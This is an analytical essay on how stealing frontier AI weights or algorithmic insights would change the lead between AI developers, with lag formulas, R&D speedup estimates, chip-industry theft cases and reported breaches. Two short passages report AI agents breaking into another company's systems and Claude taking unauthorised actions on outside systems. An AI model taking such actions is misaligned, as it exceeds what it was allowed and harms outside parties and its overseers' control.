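So far, a lead has meant a number of months on the calendar. Once AI speeds up research, a month of the leader's work can contain several ordinary months of progress, so the same *calendar lead* can hide very different *capability leads*. If the leader's speed is steady:

capability lead = calendar lead × leader's speed

If a developer does research at 20 times the ordinary speed, a follower two months behind it is missing 40 months, or more than three years, of research at the ordinary speed.

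A theft can therefore shorten the calendar lag while the capability gap grows. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and both developers work at speed 1. The leader then finishes a model that raises its speed to 4. The follower steals the model that day and starts using it two months later, but has fewer chips and reaches only speed 2. Ignoring the time it takes to train new models, the gaps develop like this:

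| Months after the theft | Calendar lag without the theft | Calendar lag with it | Capability gap without the theft (ordinary months) | Capability gap with it (ordinary months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 18 | 16 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | 24 | 20 |

In month two, the thief is only two months behind on the calendar, but its best model is behind the leader's by eight months of progress at the ordinary pace, compared with six on the day of the theft. The theft still helped, because the gap would have been 12 months without it.

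Which measure to use depends on the question. A government that wants to know how long it has to fix its software before a rival can attack needs the calendar lag. If the two sides' models will compete directly, for instance with one attacking a network the other defends, the capability gap matters more.

### How much AI speeds up research now

The most careful experiments have found the smallest speedups from AI. METR (2026), a non-profit in California that tests frontier models, ran two trials in which experienced programmers listed tasks from their own open-source projects and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. In the first trial, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. In the second, which began that August and covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, AI cut the time by 18% for programmers who had taken part before and by 4% for newcomers, but both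 of these results were too uncertain to rule out no effect.

METR thinks the second trial probably understates the gain. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without it.

Surveys give higher figures. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 how AI had changed their work. The median answers were that AI made them three times as fast and raised the value of their work 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Speed rose more than value because people use AI for jobs that would not have been worth doing by hand. Even the estimates of value may be too high, since programmers in the early 2025 trial overestimated AI's effect by 40 percentage points on average.

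The companies' own figures are higher still. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, whose median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood's best guess in April was that AI helped Anthropic about as much as if its staff worked 1.55 times as fast. Under the formula, that gain in labour speed would make research about 1.3 times as fast, while a true fourfold gain would make it 2.15 times as fast.

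Other company figures are harder to convert. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, which the company says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a standard test, Anthropic asks each new model to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude's average speedup rose from about threefold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. But Anthropic sets the test's goal in advance, and choosing what to work on is the part of research where its people still do better than Claude.

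By mid-August, agents at OpenAI worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Someone still had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Each researcher was also running more experiments than before, though the company had more chips too. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these measures.

The best evidence on overall progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with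 a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, telling METR that it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers.

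Anthropic's own estimate was similar. Its public risk report in August described the gain from AI as significant but less than twofold, which is the company's threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a confidential version gave a best guess slightly under twofold but called it plausible that Anthropic had already passed twofold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its warning threshold in July.

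Evidence from outside the companies is weaker. In its 2026 report on automated AI research, the think tank IFP found good evidence that companies are automating more of the work, but limited evidence that this was speeding up overall progress in AI capabilities. It noted that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August. A faster trend can also have causes other than automated research. Epoch found that growth in its index nearly doubled in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived.

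METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for an effect in public records up to August. Reported security flaws had jumped. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had 39 by early August, compared with six in all of 2025. But none of the seven records of algorithmic progress, including competitions to train small models quickly, showed a clear acceleration. METR suggests that AI companies may be finding such improvements and keeping them secret. That is plausible, so public records are not enough to confirm or refute what METR found at Anthropic.

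METR's figure of two covers all progress, including the part that comes from more training compute, so the research speed-up must be larger than AI's effect on the overall pace. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer that AI makes Anthropic's overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. Redwood attributes two thirds of normal progress to better algorithms and one third to more training compute, which AI does not speed up. That gives:

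1.7 = ⅔ × *s* + ⅓, so *s* ≈ 2.05

If algorithms account for only half of normal progress, as *AI 2027* assumes, *s* is 2.4. A reasonable estimate of Anthropic's research speed-up in October 2026 is therefore 2 to 2.5 times, though based on METR's wider range it could be from about 1.4 to 4.

Speeding up research this much requires a far larger speed-up in labour. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so the labour speed-up must be the square of the research speed-up. On that assumption, making research two or three times as fast requires staff to work four to nine times as fast, and perhaps ten times now that they have used up some of the easier ideas. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report working about 12 times as fast.

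### What a theft would gain

A thief's own models would already be speeding up its research. The nearest Chinese developers are about six months behind, so their models may help them about as much as Anthropic's helped Anthropic in April. Redwood guessed that the speed-up that month was 1.3, and a more generous figure would be 1.6. If a stolen model raises the speed-up to 2.2 for the usual four months between absorbing it and when the thief would have had an equal model anyway, the lasting gain is 1.1 to 1.6 months. This is in addition to whatever else the thief does with the model in those four months.

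In Redwood's formula, the thief's shortage of chips does not change this result, because it slows the thief by the same factor before and after the theft. The shortage would matter if the thief could not run enough agents, or if extra labour stopped helping once experiments became scarce enough.

Higher speed-ups would make the same theft worth much more. The table keeps the same four months.

| Speed-up without the stolen model | Speed-up with it | Lasting gain (calendar months) | Research gained (ordinary months) |
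|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.4 | 12 |
| 4 | 20 | 3.2 | 64 |

The thief gains less than four months of calendar time however much the stolen model speeds up AI research, but for a thief with chips to match the leader's, the amount of research gained has no such limit.

*R* could also grow. A follower with equal models that moves as fast as the leader did at the same stage will always be six months from the leader's present level, however fast research gets. But to move that fast, it needs either as many chips as the leader or enough copying to make up the difference. If the leader stopped releasing its best models and the follower had to do the same research with a tenth of the experiment compute, the follower would need about 17 months to do what took the leader six. A theft that took two months to absorb would then save it 15 months. With Redwood's other exponents,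 *R* would be 12 to 30 months. A close follower, and not only a country with no serious AI developer, could therefore save a year or more from a single theft.

### Could one theft be decisive?

Theft could erase more of a lead if AI progress compounds, with each better model speeding up the research that produces the next. Cotra calculates that a simple extrapolation of METR's findings leads to superintelligence within a year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. If several years of ordinary progress took place in a few months, a rival that got the crucial model three months earlier by stealing it could take part in rapid progress it would otherwise have missed.

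To overtake the leader, though, the thief would have to move faster with the same model, despite normally having fewer chips and starting two months late. It would most plausibly get that chance if the leader stopped using its model. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after agents broke into another company's systems, and then restricted work with its new Astra model. A thief that did not share OpenAI's concerns could have continued such work.

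Diminishing returns weaken the compounding argument. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, points out that researchers find the easiest ideas first and that every experiment draws on the same limited computing power. Cotra similarly argues that when progress speeds up, ideas get harder to find sooner, so AI labour has to contribute more and more just to sustain the new pace. The leader can provide that extra help with better models, but a stolen model doesn't improve by itself, so the thief's progress would tend to slow until it had a better model of its own.

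This should hurt a follower less than the leader, at least at first. Rediscovering what another developer has already made work is easier than discovering it, as the imitators of GPT-3 and o1 found. The problem gets worse as the thief catches up to the leader and has less to imitate.

In July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers". As long as that is true of the best models, the thief is also limited by its own staff, who still have to decide what to try.

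Based on the 2026 figures, a single theft would not be decisive, because the lasting gain of a month or so is smaller than the uncertainty in the measured lag. A theft would matter much more only if the stolen model made research several times faster than the thief's own models do, and the thief had enough chips to test the resulting ideas. A government could get enough chips by pooling those in its country. Future models might provide the speedup, so a state that expected only one chance to steal a model might do better to wait for one of them, if it thought the leader's security would not improve in the meantime.

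## Whether a robbed leader can rebuild its lead

A theft brings the thief closer to the leader, but the leader keeps working and can widen the gap again. In the first example, the thief only used the stolen model and did not improve it, so the gap grew by a month every month. A thief that can improve on the stolen model would fall behind more slowly, so the leader would need longer to regain its old lead.

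### How fast the gap reopens

Let *L* be the lag before the theft and *A* the absorption time, both in months. Let *a* be the number of months between the end of the stolen model's training and the theft. When the thief starts using the model, the lag is *A* + *a*.

The lag then grows at a rate that depends on *p*, the thief's pace as a share of the leader's. If *p* is 0.5, the thief covers in a month what the leader covers in half a month, so it falls another half a month behind:

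lag after *t* months = *A* + *a* + (1 − *p*) × (*t* − *A*)

The old lag returns when:

*t* = *A* + (*L* − *A* − *a*) ÷ (1 − *p*)

After a theft, *p* is normally below 1, because a thief only two months behind has less to copy and has fewer chips than the leader for finding its own improvements. The formulas treat *p* as constant until the old lag returns, after which the thief keeps up with the leader as it did before.

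The table uses the same case as before, in which the lag is six months, absorption takes two months and the theft happens on the day training ends. The fast leader works at twice the thief's pace and the slow leader at 1.25 times.

| Months after the theft | Lag behind the fast leader (months) | Lag behind the slow leader (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 4 | 2.8 |
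| 10 | 6 | 3.6 |
| 16 | 6 | 4.8 |
| 22 | 6 | 6 |

The fast leader regains its old lead in month 10, and the slow leader does so in month 22. If the thief matched the leader's pace, the leader would never regain it. If the stolen model is already three months old, the thief's lag falls only to five months, and the fast leader recovers its old lead in month 4.

One rough way to estimate *p* is Redwood's formula, which implies that a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute for experiments does research at about 35% of the leader's speed, or 20% to 50% with the other exponents. The old lead would then return in about month eight, with a range of seven to ten.

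The second estimate comes from the months after DeepSeek released R1. The gap between American and Chinese models on Epoch's index grew from three points in January 2025 to nine in November. At 14 points a year, the American developers gained almost 12 points in those ten months, so the Chinese developers gained almost six, or half as many. With a *p* of 0.5, the robbed leader regains its old lead in month 10. The scores are uncertain by several points, so this is only a check that the first estimate is not wildly wrong.

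Schneider told CFR that the Chinese lag had followed a similar pattern, falling from 18 months to nine after ChatGPT appeared, rising to 12 and then falling to about six. By that count, the American lead has regrown at least once, though it then shrank again without any known theft.

### Why the leader tends to pull away

The leader's biggest advantage is computing power for research. Epoch AI found that AI companies spend most of their research compute on experiments rather than on the final training runs that produce their models. A thief gets the product of one final run, but it still needs new experiments to build the next model, and the leader can run far more of them. Copying does not remove the need for experiments. MiniMax and Zhipu AI can study every public American model, yet they also spend much more on experiments than on final runs.

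Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues that this advantage compounds because more chips allow more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, which get more out of every chip. It cites a projection that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it tightened export controls and stopped distillation. Anthropic has a commercial interest in both policies, so its forecast deserves some caution. But Epoch AI, which does not sell models, also thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years.

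The performance effect that Pilz and colleagues describe is a more general reason to expect the lead to return. It lets the developers that spend the most on compute reach each new capability first. These leaders also raise their spending faster than everyone else and design some of their own chips. Even after a theft lets a follower skip ahead once, the leader is still the most likely to reach the next capability first.

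Epoch AI notes that companies with few chips have more reason to try risky ideas that might save compute, while a leader may avoid the risk in a very expensive training run. DeepSeek developed the training method behind R1 while short of chips. But Epoch points out that OpenAI and Google came up with most of the largest advances, including reasoning models.

The leader keeps its staff, too. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic typically earn about $350,000 a year, according to Epoch AI, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even adjusted for the cost of living, the American salaries are about twice as high. Leaders can also learn quickly from rivals. Epoch has heard second-hand that Anthropic reproduced the idea behind o1 within about two weeks of its announcement. If a thief used a stolen model to make a real advance and released the result, the leader might soon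 have the advance too.

Leading companies now replace their best models every few months. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the month before the leak described in eWeek's *Leaked Anthropic AI Model Raises ‘Unprecedented’ Security Concerns*. By late March, it had finished training the much stronger Mythos (Fortune, 2026). It released Fable 5 in June. By mid-August, its staff were heavily using an unreleased "Model 2" that was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). By early September, Forkast was covering the launch of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

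A new best model has appeared about every two months, and OpenAI's releases in early 2026 came even closer together. If a thief needed two months to put a stolen model to use, the leader would therefore have a better one by about then.

However, the number of releases can exaggerate the pace of progress. Model 2 was a smaller step than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, users disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, three of the models Anthropic released during the year.

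### Why the old lead might not return

A thief could train the stolen model further, so that its next model starts from the leader's work, but this head start fades as effective compute grows unless the thief can steal again. Suppose, generously, that the thief can add its own training to the leader's with nothing lost. By the time it could have trained an equal model by itself, the combined model has twice the effective compute of the stolen one. At the growth rates used earlier, 14- to 50-fold a year, that doubling puts the thief two to three months ahead of where it would be without the theft. Seven to ten months later, the thief can do ten times as much training of its own, so the leader's contribution adds only a tenth and the head start is less than half a month.

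Losing revenue could do more lasting damage, because revenue pays for the leader's research. For this reason, Schneider sees open-weight models that come close to the best closed ones as a serious long-term threat to American AI companies. Publishing the stolen weights would be a greater threat, since customers could get the leader's own model for little more than the cost of running it. But a government that kept the model for its spies and soldiers would not take any of the leader's customers.

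Anthropic's accounts give some idea of how a robbed leader would cope. Its revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz calls that disappointing by the company's standards and attributes much of it to a period when its models compared less well with its rivals'. On that account, customers responded within a few months. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, enough to keep its research going through several bad quarters. But it had promised to spend roughly $800 billion on compute, about six times its cash, and needed future revenue or new investors to pay for the rest.

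A robbed company would also have to repair its security, which takes time and people. Anthropic told investors that it had delayed the first stage of training for a new model by more than a month to better protect its weights from theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

Anthropic made a broader change after Claude took unauthorised actions on outside systems. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, assigned some of its training researchers to security and safeguards, and stopped developing new product features. Neither response followed a known theft, and a company whose best model had just been stolen would probably do more.

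In the model, each month without progress by the leader delays the return of the old lag by 1 ÷ (1 − *p*) months, which is two months for the fast leader and five for the slow one. Delaying a single training run has a smaller effect because other work continues, and it can be worthwhile if it prevents a theft that would save a close follower four months. But the leader's domestic rivals keep making progress during the delay. Fortune (2026) described Anthropic and OpenAI as trying to show their concern for safety without slowing down so much that customers leave for a more capable competitor.

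Even a leader that fully rebuilds its lead can do so too late to prevent harm. Anthropic's *2028* reports that the developers of Firefox, with access to Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A company with a six-month lead can give defenders that long to make such repairs before a rival has an equally capable model. A theft cuts that time to two months, and even the fast leader's lead stays below six months until month 10. If the thief breaks into a power company's network in month 3, rebuilding the lead later does not undo the attack.

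In some fields, the leader may reach a *performance ceiling*, Pilz and colleagues' term for the point where further improvement makes little practical difference. Programs that recognise handwritten digits reached one in the early 2000s, when they passed 99% accuracy, and smaller developers could then catch up. If a stolen model were already good enough for some task, building a better one would not give the leader back a useful lead in that task.

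### A leader that stayed ahead: TSMC

Two older thefts of trade secrets ended very differently for the companies that were robbed. In the early 2000s, TSMC of Taiwan was the leading manufacturer of chips designed by other companies, and SMIC was a new competitor in Shanghai.

According to TSMC, SMIC offered its engineers stock and expected them to bring TSMC's latest technology with them. An SMIC officer emailed a TSMC employee to ask for six *process flows*, step-by-step recipes for making chips, along with target measurements and types of equipment. The officer explained that "we need a lot of material to set up the new operation". A witness estimated that SMIC had copied 90% of its process for 0.18-micron logic chips. TSMC also bought an SMIC chip on the open market, examined it and found features strikingly similar to its own.

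These were TSMC's claims in a lawsuit, which SMIC at first called baseless. In 2005 SMIC agreed to pay $175 million over six years, according to an article on the law firm Keker's website. TSMC sued again the next year, alleging that SMIC had broken the agreement and used TSMC's secrets in more advanced processes, with features of 0.13 microns and below. A jury found for TSMC on 61 of 65 trade-secret claims, according to LexisNexis' *TSMC v. SMIC*. In November 2009 SMIC agreed to pay $200 million on top of the $135 million it had already paid, according to TSMC (2009). It also gave TSMC about 8% of its shares, according to SMIC (2009).

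SMIC had by then become China's top chipmaker, but TSMC was still the world's largest contract chipmaker, according to IndustryWeek's *China's Top Chip Maker to Pay $200 Million to TSMC*. TSMC remains well ahead in 2026.

SMIC's theft from TSMC is strong evidence that a leader can survive a theft, because SMIC got more than a thief would get from a model's weights alone. Process flows are more like algorithmic insights than like weights, and SMIC also hired people who knew how to use them. That probably helped it with more than one generation of chips. TSMC stayed ahead because it kept developing new processes that its customers wanted.

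The later years are harder to interpret, because Chinese chipmakers cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, which use extreme ultraviolet light. Anthropic's *2028* describes those machines as essential for competing with the leaders. TSMC's lead today therefore comes partly from export controls and partly from its own pace. Chipmaking also moves more slowly than AI. A rival has to build a factory before it can use a stolen recipe, which gives the victim years to respond.

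### A leader that lost its market: American Superconductor

American Superconductor, or AMSC, made electrical systems for wind turbines. Its main customer was Sinovel, a Chinese turbine manufacturer that had agreed to buy more than $800 million of its products and services.

On 7 March 2011, an AMSC engineer in Austria whom Sinovel had recruited secretly copied the source code for software that regulates the flow of electricity from wind turbines to the grid. Evidence at trial showed that Sinovel wanted the code to build new turbines and upgrade existing ones without paying AMSC, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Court Imposes Maximum Fine on Sinovel Wind Group*. Sinovel installed software made from the stolen code in several turbines in Massachusetts.

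Sinovel refused a contracted shipment on 31 March, just over three weeks after the theft. AMSC (2011) told investors that it believed Sinovel was trying to reduce its stock of parts. The stolen code allowed Sinovel to drop its orders (IndustryWeek, *China Wind Turbine Maker Guilty of Stealing US Trade Secrets*, 2018). AMSC's revenue fell from $286.6 million to $76.5 million in the year to March 2012, mainly because Sinovel had stopped buying.

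AMSC lost almost 700 jobs, more than half its workforce, and over $1 billion in market value. After Sinovel was convicted in 2018 of stealing trade secrets, an American prosecutor said it had "nearly destroyed" AMSC, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Company Sinovel Wind Group Convicted of Theft of Trade Secrets*. The court put AMSC's losses at more than $550 million, but Sinovel settled for $57.5 million, about a tenth of that.

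AMSC eventually recovered, though in a different business. It had revenue of $299.2 million in the year to March 2026 (AMSC, 2026). Even before allowing for inflation, that is less than the $316.0 million it earned in the year to March 2010 (Shepard, 2011, *AMSC Reports Full-Year Fiscal 2010 and First Quarter Fiscal 2011 Financial Results*). Only $47.8 million of the 2026 revenue came from wind power, and the rest came from equipment for electricity grids.

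Sinovel could do this damage without overtaking AMSC's engineers because it was AMSC's main customer and the existing version of the software was good enough for its turbines. Developing a better version would not have won back Sinovel's orders.

A leading AI company sells to many customers, and a foreign thief is unlikely to be its main one, which makes it less exposed. But a thief could also put the stolen weights online for anyone to use, while SMIC could sell only what its own factories made, and this makes the company more exposed. The damage would then depend on how many customers still wanted the newest model. Schneider, writing about open-weight models, asked how many business uses really need the next version of Mythos. If most do not, a thief who published a stolen model could keep costing the leader revenue after its technical lead had returned.

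## One theft compared with lasting access to a developer's networks

After a single theft, the leader can regain its lead by building new models, since the thief has only the one it stole. *Persistent compromise*, which is undetected access to a developer's networks or staff for months or years, lets the thief copy the new models too. While that access lasts, the thief stays within a few months of the leader and can also see how the leader builds its models.

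### Twelve months of each

Suppose the thief copies a new model every *c* months, each time on the day the leader finishes training it, and needs the absorption time, *A*, to put each copy to use. On the day a copy comes into use, the thief is *A* months behind. It then falls another month behind every month until the next copy is ready, so its lag moves between two limits:

lowest lag = *A*

highest lag = *A* + *c*, or the lag without any theft if that is smaller

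The table compares stealing a single model with stealing one every three months, with the first theft on the same day in both cases. As before, the follower is six months behind, needs two months to absorb a model and doesn't improve on what it steals.

| Months after the first theft | Lag after one theft (months) | Lag with continuing access (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
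| 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 12 | 6 | 3 |

The single theft gives the follower a better model than its own for four months of the year, and continuing access gives it one for ten months. The follower's average lag over the year is 5.3 months with one theft and 3.8 months with continuing access.

Continuing access never lets this thief catch up with the leader, because each copy is two months old when the thief starts using it. The leader has recently finished a new model about every two months, and copying weights more often than that does not help.

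The time needed to absorb each model can also limit what the thief gains from lasting access. If its only team needs four months per model, it can switch models only every four months, however often it copies them. Its lag then varies between four months and the original six, so the access helps little. But later copies should be easier to absorb than the first, because successive models from one developer usually share much of their code and design. If each later copy takes one month to absorb, the lag varies between one month and four.

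The benefit also lasts a few months after the access ends. If the developer finds the intruder in month 10, the thief still has the copy it took in month 9, and its lag doesn't return to six months until month 15.

### What else the thief can see

Some of what an intruder finds makes the stolen weights more useful. The code that runs the model can shorten absorption by up to three months. The thief can use internal test results to check that its copy performs as it should, even if the leader has never released that model. It can also learn from plans and schedules when the next training run will end, and so when a copy would be most valuable.

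Records of failed experiments may be worth more to a thief with few chips than to one with many. A thief with a tenth of the leader's compute can't repeat all of the leader's experiments, but it could in principle keep up if the leader's notes let it skip nine in ten. In practice, the notes would save less work, because some results depend on the leader's data and chips, and the thief would want to check the important results.

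Researchers' notes used to be hard to exploit because there were so many of them. OpenAI keeps most of its code in one large repository, and anyone at the company with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). The repository's size and complexity may have deterred some intruders, but AI agents can now search it. OpenAI says it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls.

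The leader's algorithmic insights are probably the most durable thing to steal. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), notes that a thief with a better training method, unlike one with stolen weights, has no model yet but can use the method in every model it trains from then on. The study's example is training models on people's ratings of answers, which made chatbots much more useful. A rival that learned this technique before it was published could have improved any language model it trained.

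### Could stolen insights save years?

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that theft or leakage of insights "could compress years of AI progress for adversaries". Their main numerical support is the eight-month halving time that Ho and colleagues found, which amounts to an almost threefold gain in efficiency a year. That figure measures how fast the whole field improved, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say they do not try to quantify the effect of stealing particular insights.

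The lag formula from earlier gives a rough idea of what the insights are worth. If stolen insights multiply the thief's effective compute by a factor of *f*, and effective compute grows *g*-fold a year, then:

months saved = 12 × ln *f* ÷ ln *g*

Suppose a thief's algorithms are six months behind the leader's. At the rate Ho and colleagues found, six months of progress amounts to a factor of about 1.7, and catching up completely saves the thief about two and a half months. At Epoch AI's faster rate of tenfold a year, the factor is about 3.2 and the saving is three and a half months. For the thief to save two years, its algorithms would have to be about five years behind at the slower rate, or almost three and a half years behind at the faster one.

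Some insights take the leader years to find, so "years" fairly describes the work a thief could avoid. But it greatly overstates the calendar time a close follower would save at the 2026 pace, which is two and a half to three and a half months. That saving lasts as long as the access to the networks, while the saving from one stolen model disappears after a few months.

RAND's study gives better evidence of how insights leak than of what they are worth. It drew on 20 experts, most of them in security and only one with expertise in AI research. They rated human spying and weaknesses in staffing and procedures as highly feasible routes for attackers at every level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also point to DeepSeek, which used about a tenth of the compute behind comparable American models, as evidence that good algorithms can make up for a lack of chips. But they also say DeepSeek did this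 partly through its own innovations and distillation, so the case doesn't show what theft would add.

They also note that some insights give an advantage for only weeks before other developers find them, while some may stay valuable for years. The idea behind o1 gave a relatively short advantage, since DeepSeek reproduced it within four months.

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the essay series *Situational Awareness* that stealing the leaders' algorithmic secrets would be worth at least as much to China as a tenfold larger computing cluster. By the formula, a tenfold gain is worth seven to ten months. But the secrets would provide that gain only if the thief's algorithms were one to two years behind. Aschenbrenner expected American labs to be years ahead if they kept their secrets. The nearest Chinese developers were about six months behind in 2026, so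 either the secrets leaked or Chinese engineers did well without them.

He also quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed that China was already getting nightly copies of all American AI research and code. Andreessen offered no evidence. If Andreessen was right, China has the measured six-month lag despite almost complete access to the leaders' insights, and more spying of that kind would narrow the gap very little.

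### A kilobyte a month

Insights also take up much less data than weights. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, considers the most useful ten kilobytes of what a leading developer learned in the past month. Dean counts the theft of one of those kilobytes, roughly 170 English words, as a serious breach. The forecast assumes that a thief would need to move about two terabytes a month to steal a model's weights. Dean puts the difference at around a million times, but two terabytes is about two billion times one kilobyte.

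A kilobyte can hold an idea, but not the engineering needed to implement it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a complete training system, which can take tens of thousands of lines of code. A kilobyte of useful information is more likely to be a sentence such as "this method works at large scale and these four do not", which someone could pass on in conversation.

The forecast therefore pays close attention to people. These are Dean's estimates and projections from April 2025, not counts of known spies:

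| Period | Staff at the leading US developer with access to key secrets | Share leaking them to China |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 1,000 | 0.5% |
| 2026 | about 2,000 | 1% |
| During 2027 | about 200 | at least one person plausible |
| End of 2027 | about 100 | none |

The first row implies five people and the second implies 20. Dean bases the starting rate of 0.5% on the share of spies among the thousand or so most important staff of the Manhattan Project. That is one historical case, and AI companies differ from it in many ways. For instance, they hire from abroad more freely, but their staff can also earn a great deal by staying loyal.

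Even so, it is hard to shut out every spy. If each person independently had a 0.5% chance of working for a rival, a group of 200 would have a 63% chance of containing at least one spy, and a group of 50 would have a 22% chance. Aschenbrenner thinks that only dozens of people at a company truly need the implementation details of a given breakthrough, so limiting access to a group of 50 may be feasible.

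### How long intruders have stayed

Known cases suggest that hackers can keep access to a network for a year or more. The longest case was probably at Nortel, a Canadian telecom equipment maker. In 2012 the Wall Street Journal reported that hackers, apparently working from China, had been inside Nortel's network since at least 2000. They took technical papers, research reports, business plans and employees' emails. Nortel noticed the intrusion in 2004 but responded weakly, and the hackers still had access when the company went bankrupt in 2009.

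Nobody has shown publicly who received the documents or how much time the documents saved them. Nortel also faced an accounting scandal and a collapse in demand, so its failure is poor evidence of what the spying achieved.

The best figures on how long intruders keep access come from a 2013 report by the security company Mandiant on APT1, a group it linked to a unit of the Chinese army. APT1 had stolen data from at least 141 organisations since 2006. It kept its access for an average of 356 days, and its longest intrusion lasted 1,764 days, almost five years. It took product designs, manufacturing methods, test results, business plans and emails. From one victim it took 6.5 terabytes of compressed data in ten months, more than four times the size of Kimi K3's weights.

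At the leading developers' recent pace, an intruder who stayed 356 days would see about six new models. These cases are old, though, and most of the victims were probably watching their networks less closely than an AI company does now. On the other hand, the most successful intrusions may never have been discovered, so the cases could understate how long intruders can stay.

Linwei Ding used his access as a Google engineer to copy more than 500 files to a personal account over about a year from May 2022. Google discovered this only at the end of 2023. In March 2024, American prosecutors charged him with four counts of stealing trade secrets and alleged that he was secretly working for two Chinese technology companies, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in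 January 2026.

Ding's files covered Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer, but not the weights of a leading model. Such files could help a country build and run its own computing systems, which is where Chinese developers are weakest, but turning chip designs into working data centres would take years. Nothing public suggests that either Chinese company gained a measurable amount of time.

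### What intruders have reached at AI developers

Publicly reported breaches at AI developers have been shorter or shallower. In early 2023, a hacker took details about the design of OpenAI's technology from an online forum where its staff discussed their work, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*. In April 2023, OpenAI told its staff and board about the breach but did not disclose it publicly.

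In the Hacktron intrusion of July 2026, three researchers used Anthropic's Claude to get into an OpenAI employee's account and from there into the company's main code repository. The intrusion became public that September. The Wall Street Journal's sources said the repository contained OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets", according to *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026). It did not contain weights, according to *3个人+Claude，攻进OpenAI核心代码库！AI正在降低黑客门槛* (张), a Chinese account of the Journal's report. The researchers stopped when they realised they might be looking at sensitive material, and OpenAI found they had read only a limited amount.

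OpenAI fixed the problem within 14 hours, but only because the researchers reported it. A patch for one of the flaws they used had been available for about a year, but the company that hosted OpenAI's forum had not installed it. A spy who found the same route and said nothing might have kept access for much longer. This incident is the strongest public evidence that a capable state could have reached a leading developer's insights in 2026.

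Two months later, OpenAI staff found a recording device in an executive conference room. Prosecutors allege that an OpenAI engineer, who had worked there since July 2025, installed it about two days earlier, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026). Officials say the device was meant to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). AsiaOne reports that the engineer was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was recruiting for an AI venture. No court has ruled on these allegations.

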